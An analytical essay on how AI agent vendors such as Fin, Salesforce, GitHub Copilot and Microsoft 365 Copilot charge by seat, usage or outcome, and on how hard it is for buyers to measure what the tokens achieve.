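Charging by use protects a seller's margin and shows customers what their tokens cost. Nadella predicts that customers will increasingly compare this cost with the outcomes they get. The cost is easier to find than the outcomes. *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that companies track their token bills because the number appears on an invoice. The invoice shows what the tokens achieved only if the seller charges for results, and then the seller usually decides what counts as a result.

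### What a firm has to know

A firm first needs a definition of success that somebody can apply to each case. It cares whether the customer's problem went away, but it can't see that directly. It can easily check that the customer didn't contact it again within seven days, but that is also true of a customer who gave up.

Measuring an outcome also requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. Suppose an agent settles 6,000 customer inquiries a month at $1 each, and 2,500 of those customers would otherwise have found the answer on the firm's help pages. The agent has added only 3,500 settled inquiries, at a cost of $1.71 each.

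Outcomes are harder to attribute when people and software share the work. If a sales team starts using an AI assistant and sales rise 10%, the cause could be the assistant, a new product or a rival's price increase. The firm could give the assistant to a random half of its salespeople and compare the halves. But if individual results typically vary by 30% around the average, a comparison of 20 people with 20 others has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so a true gain of 10% would be hard to distinguish from chance. The firm would need roughly 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and most firms don't have 280 salespeople doing the same job.

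People change their behavior when they are rewarded for a number. The leaderboards that ranked teams by token use encouraged waste, and a leaderboard of closed support cases would encourage staff to close cases early. A seller that charges for each closed case is also tempted to close cases early.

### When a support case counts as resolved

Customer support should be one of the easiest places to measure outcomes, because firms handle thousands of similar cases and customers can say whether they got help. Sellers have also gone furthest there in charging for results. Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per outcome for its support agent, on top of a $49 monthly plan that includes the first 50 outcomes. Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, explained the rules to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*.

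| What happens | Fin | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Billed | Billed |
| The customer asks for a person | Free | Free, unless the final feedback is positive |
| The customer goes silent after an answer | Billed after 24 hours | Billed after two hours of messaging or ten minutes by voice |
| The customer goes silent after a question from the agent | Free | Billed on the same terms as above |

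Salesforce also requires at least two turns of messages, which excludes people who leave immediately. The last Salesforce entry follows from its general rule, since Raje mentioned no exception for unanswered questions.

Both companies therefore count a conversation as a success if the customer says nothing more. Fin calls this an "assumed resolution" and says it includes frustrated customers who leave after an answer. When Salesforce (2026) launched its scheme in June, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's rules this applies only to customers who say they are unhappy. He told Martin that if someone closes the tab, Salesforce has "no visibility into why".

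Some silent customers did get what they needed, since few people thank a chatbot, but the seller's records can't distinguish them from customers who gave up. Suppose Fin's agent handles 10,000 conversations and counts 7,000 as resolved, but 1,000 of those customers gave up. At 99 cents each, the firm using the agent pays $6,930, or about $1.16 for each real resolution. The overcharge is small, but if one in ten of the people who gave up takes $200 of business elsewhere, the firm loses $20,000 while its reports still show a 70% resolution rate.

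The rule also gives the seller an incentive to make human support staff hard to reach, since the seller earns 99 cents when a frustrated customer leaves and nothing when that customer asks for a person. Fin partly guards against this. Its agent hands frustrated customers to a person by default, at no charge, and Fin cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help. If the customer phones instead, the conversation presumably still counts as resolved.

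In Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026), Intercom co-founder Des Traynor says "we're charging when we did the work properly". He distinguishes a resolution from a "deflection", the industry's word for keeping a customer away from human staff. But the silence rule counts some deflections as resolutions.

Intercom now also charges when Fin completes a procedure that the client firm designed to end with a handoff to an employee. Intercom explained in March 2026 that success was no longer a simple yes or no as the agent took on harder work. For example, Fin might collect an order number and photographs of a damaged table before passing the case to an employee. This can save the employee several minutes, but the firm pays for both the outcome and the employee.

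Fin's average resolution rate was 67% in March. Salesforce (2026) reported a rate of 76% in September, when it completed its purchase of the company. The agent probably improved, but Fin also counts assumed resolutions, so neither rate measures how many customers got help.

A firm can estimate for itself how many assumed resolutions are false by following up 400 randomly chosen customers who went silent and looking for later contact by phone, email or chat. If 60 of them had to ask again, about 15% of assumed resolutions were false, give or take 3.5 percentage points. At $3 per follow-up, this would cost $1,200. The firm could also get a baseline by sending a random tenth of its customers straight to employees and comparing how often each group gets back in touch.

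### What buyers count

Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business*, reports that monitoring token use across teams is becoming a priority for finance chiefs, but says the bigger question is whether that use produces measurable business value. Uber capped its token spending but could not connect that spending to useful features.

Other firms count hours saved, which is closer to an outcome but easy to overvalue. If 100 employees who cost $60 an hour each save 20 minutes a day, the firm can report savings of $40,000 a month. But its payroll hasn't changed, so it gains only if the employees do something useful with the time. Employees also often estimate the saved time themselves. METR's pilot measured working time directly, but most firms don't run experiments.

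The outcomes Nadella has in mind are business results, such as refunds that follow the firm's policy or claims it doesn't have to reopen. Unilever went further than counting hours by building a benchmark for its trade claims, but a benchmark predicts results in use rather than recording them. It isn't clear how many firms have got this far.

The evidence on how firms pay is better. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing, based on a survey of 830 people who make decisions about business software. The random error is under three percentage points. The meaning of a "yes" is more uncertain, since a firm could fairly give that answer if it had one such contract among fifty, or if it paid for assumed resolutions. The survey took place in the first half of 2026,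 before Salesforce began charging by resolution.

Sellers have been moving towards hybrid pricing, which usually combines a fixed fee with a charge for use. *Salesforce Runs Three Agentforce Pricing Models Simultaneously* (2026) reports that the share of business-to-business companies using it rose from 27% to 41%, while the share charging mainly by seat fell from 21% to 15%. Companies changed their prices an average of 3.6 times in 2025, which suggests that few have found a scheme they are happy with.

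### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose a seller offers an AI support agent to a firm that employs 60 support staff and receives 10,000 conversations a month. Each conversation costs the seller 30 cents in inference, and the agent resolves 60% of them. The seller could charge $100 a month per seat, charge twice the cost of the tokens used, or charge $1 per resolved conversation. In an ordinary month, each scheme would bring in $6,000.

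| | Seller's inference cost | Bill by seat | Bill by use | Bill by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Twice as many conversations | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Twice the tokens per conversation | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Agent resolves only 30% | $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Agent resolves 90% | $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

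With per-seat pricing, the seller pays the marginal cost and the customer bears the risk that the agent fails. With usage pricing, the customer bears both. With outcome pricing, the seller pays the marginal cost and bears some of the risk of failure, so it makes no gross profit if conversations need twice as many tokens as expected or if the agent resolves half as many conversations as expected.

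Outcome pricing covers less of the customer's risk than it seems to. If the agent resolves only 30% of conversations, employees have to handle another 3,000. At $5 of employee time each, the firm spends an extra $15,000, while its bill from the seller falls by $3,000.

Per-seat pricing has a further problem when an agent works well. If the agent resolves 90% of conversations, employees handle 1,000 instead of 4,000. If the firm then cut its support staff in proportion, from 60 to 15, the seat bill would fall to $1,500. That is less than the inference costs, so the seller would lose money.

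### GitHub Copilot's change of meter

GitHub Copilot used to sell each user a monthly plan with a set number of "premium requests". This worked while requests were similar, but stopped working once a single request could start an agent session lasting hours. Nadella said in an interview at Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026, transcribed in Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, that Microsoft had set a price per user before it understood how intensively people would use agents. It had expected developers to use Copilot to complete lines of code and perhaps hand over a task, and hadn't planned for people who launched thousands of agents that ran all day.

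In April, GitHub called the old arrangement "no longer sustainable" and announced that from 1 June, chats and agents would use up "AI Credits" according to the tokens they consumed, at each model's listed price. The monthly fees stayed at $10 or $39 for the two main individual plans and $19 or $39 per user for the two business plans, but each now bought credits equal in value to the fee, which made a seat something like a prepaid balance. Suggestions that complete a line of code remained included in the fee and unmetered, presumably because they cost so little.

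GitHub removed one protection against large bills by no longer letting users who ran out of requests continue with a cheaper model. In return, it let businesses set spending limits for the whole company, a department or a single user, and pool their employees' credits. With 100 users at $19 each, the pool is $1,900. If ten heavy users each need $100 of credits and the other 90 each need $5, the total is $1,450 and the company pays nothing extra. Without pooling, it would pay $810 more for the heavy users, while most of the light users' credits would go unused.

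GitHub also gave existing business customers extra credits for the first three months. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) notes that the included credits then fell from $30 to $19 per user on one plan and from $70 to $39 on the other. A company with 100 users on the cheaper plan and $2,700 of monthly use would have paid nothing extra in August and $800 in September.

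Many developers were angry. One posted a projection that a bill of about $50 a month would rise to about $3,000. The real bill was probably lower, since such a projection assumes that the user changes nothing, but it suggests how much computing some users had been getting for their fee. GAPVelocity AI's *GitHub Copilot AI Credits Explained* reports that some people on GitHub's discussion page wanted refunds on annual plans, and others asked what would happen when usage was high but the results were poor. Under usage pricing, they pay whatever the result, so an agent that works on the wrong file for an hour uses as many credits as one that spends the hour fixing the bug.

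The change doesn't seem to have driven users away. On 24 June, GitHub's technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff that June was its best month ever and that use had jumped since the change, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026). He gave no figures. Business customers still had their extra credits in June, and GitHub had said it would loosen its usage limits once the new billing began, so some of the jump may have come from work that the old limits had blocked.

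GitHub was also short of capacity. It had paused some sign-ups in April to keep the service reliable. On the day the new billing began, GitHub (2026) was still turning away new individual subscribers, while offering existing ones a larger plan called Copilot Max. GitHub (2026) did not announce that it was reopening sign-ups for its business plans until late August. Growth in these months came largely from people who already had Copilot.

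The growth in agent credits that Microsoft reported in October is stronger evidence, because GitHub's extra credits had ended a month before the quarter did. Customers evidently kept using agents after they could see what each session cost. They may not have compared the results with that cost, though, because some of these credits are included with each seat and a company may not notice that it is wasting them.

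### Seats plus credits in Microsoft 365

Microsoft is bringing a similar mixture to its office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers pay for seats and can also pay for credits when they use agents. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of customers actively using credits grew by more than 75% between July and September, though Microsoft didn't give the starting number.

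Microsoft planned to make usage-based billing the default from 1 December for small firms that buy new Copilot Business subscriptions through its partners, though they could opt out (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). The plan included an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Microsoft moved the date from 2 November to give partners another month to test the billing.

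Nadella told investors in October that charging for use opens up "business-funded demand", with spending tied directly to the value that agents deliver. The first claim makes sense, because a sales department that wants an agent to prepare customer visits can pay for the credits from its own budget, without asking the company to buy seats for everyone. The claim about value goes too far. Credits measure how much an agent does, so the department also pays when the agent prepares notes on the wrong customer.

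Per-user pricing persists because finance departments like to know next year's bill. Nadella told Latent Space that a price per user mainly helps someone who has to set a budget, and is really "a set of entitlements to usage". On this view, per-user and metered pricing both charge for usage, and the customer chooses how much to buy in advance.

### Salesforce's four prices

Salesforce has tried four ways of charging for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. In October 2024 it charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent helped. In May 2025 it added credits, at 10 cents for each action an agent takes, such as looking up an order (Salesforce, 2025). Later that year it introduced seats from $125 a month, with unmetered use by employees. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reported that chief executive Marc Benioff expected a return to seats because customers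 wanted predictable bills, and that the company wasn't worried about losing seats if its customers employed fewer people. In July 2026 Salesforce began charging $2 per resolution.

Current prices can be compared directly. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of a firm whose customers ask where their order is 20 times a day, or 600 times a month. Each request takes two actions.

| Scheme | Cost per request | Cost per month |
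|---|---|---|
| Credits, 10 cents per action | $0.20 | $120 |
| $2 per conversation | $2.00 | $1,200 |
| $2 per resolution, if the agent resolves 70% | $1.40 | $840 |

The 70% is the share of inquiries that Salesforce says Agentforce resolves on Salesforce's own help site. For simple requests like these, paying by resolution is cheaper than paying by action only if the agent resolves fewer than one in ten. At a 70% resolution rate, it is cheaper only if a request takes more than 14 actions. Credits don't cover some costs, including charges for querying data, and the ready-made Help Agent saves the firm the work of building one. But a firm that already has a working agent for order inquiries would pay a lot to avoid being charged for requests the agent fails to resolve.

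Salesforce has also begun to negotiate contracts that tie payment to business results. Le Fil IA's *Comment Salesforce revoit sa facturation de l'IA* (2026), a summary of a report in The Information, describes charges based on the extra revenue from sales that AI helps to close, or on the money saved by automating support. It warns of disputes over which sales count. Under a contract for 5% of added revenue, Salesforce would receive $50,000 if the two sides credit the agent with $1 million of new sales, but $10,000 if they credit it with $200,000. As in the example of the 40 salespeople, the data may not show which figure is right.

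Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* raises the question of who will audit the value of an outcome. If a customer disputes a Help Agent outcome, Salesforce offers a report with full transcripts. The transcripts can show whether Salesforce applied its rules correctly, but a customer that doubts the rules needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as later phone calls. Constellation Research also lists Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems among companies that offer or promote outcome pricing, so this problem will come up in other kinds of work, many of them harder to judge than a question about a late parcel.

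### Why customers may not want to pay for outcomes

About 20 minutes into the Build interview, the hosts asked Nadella to choose between pricing by outcome, by token and by enterprise bundle. He expected all three to have a place, but doubted that customers would stay with outcome pricing. He said that "most people love outcomes until they have an outcome", and that it then feels like paying a royalty. He described customers who had asked for outcome pricing, realized that the seller would share in their gains, and wanted to go back to paying per user and by consumption.

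The invented support agent shows why they might. The firm pays $6,000 by use whether the agent resolves 90% of conversations or 30%, but by outcome it pays $9,000 at 90% and $3,000 at 30%. Before the firm has tried the agent, the outcome price works like insurance. Once it knows that the agent works, it would rather pay by use. Customers whose agents fail would rather pay by outcome, so a seller that offers both schemes may be left with mostly unprofitable outcome customers. It would then have to raise the outcome price, which would drive away more of the customers whose agents work.

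Nadella gave no count of these customers, and he has an interest in the claim because Microsoft earns its money from seats and consumption. The main evidence against it is Fin, which has charged for results while growing to more than 30,000 customers. This suggests that customers don't see a low price for a small, frequent outcome as a royalty. A firm that pays 99 cents to avoid $5 of an employee's time may not care what the tokens cost. Nadella's doubt seems more likely to hold for contracts that take a share of revenue or savings, where the bill grows with the customer's success even if the seller's costs don't.

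### Measuring outcomes without paying by them

Nadella predicted that customers would measure token costs against outcomes, not that they would pay by outcome. Customers can do either without the other. Unilever could compare models on its trade claims even if it paid for every token. A firm that pays Fin for each resolution may accept Fin's count and never check whether its customers got help. It also has no token bill to compare with outcomes. Fin bears the token cost and has its own models to keep it down, so Fin makes the comparison that Nadella expects customers to make.

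Usage pricing gives customers more reason to measure outcomes, because they pay even when the agent fails. If Nadella is right that most of them will return to per-seat and consumption pricing, they will need their own evals and records of what happened after each case. His doubt about outcome pricing therefore fits his prediction better than it first appears.

Buyers' behavior so far only partly supports the prediction. They watch token costs much more closely than they did a year ago and set limits, and many keep buying after they see the price. But there is little public evidence that they calculate the cost per result they have checked. In customer support, where this is easiest, the usual count of results still includes customers who closed the tab.
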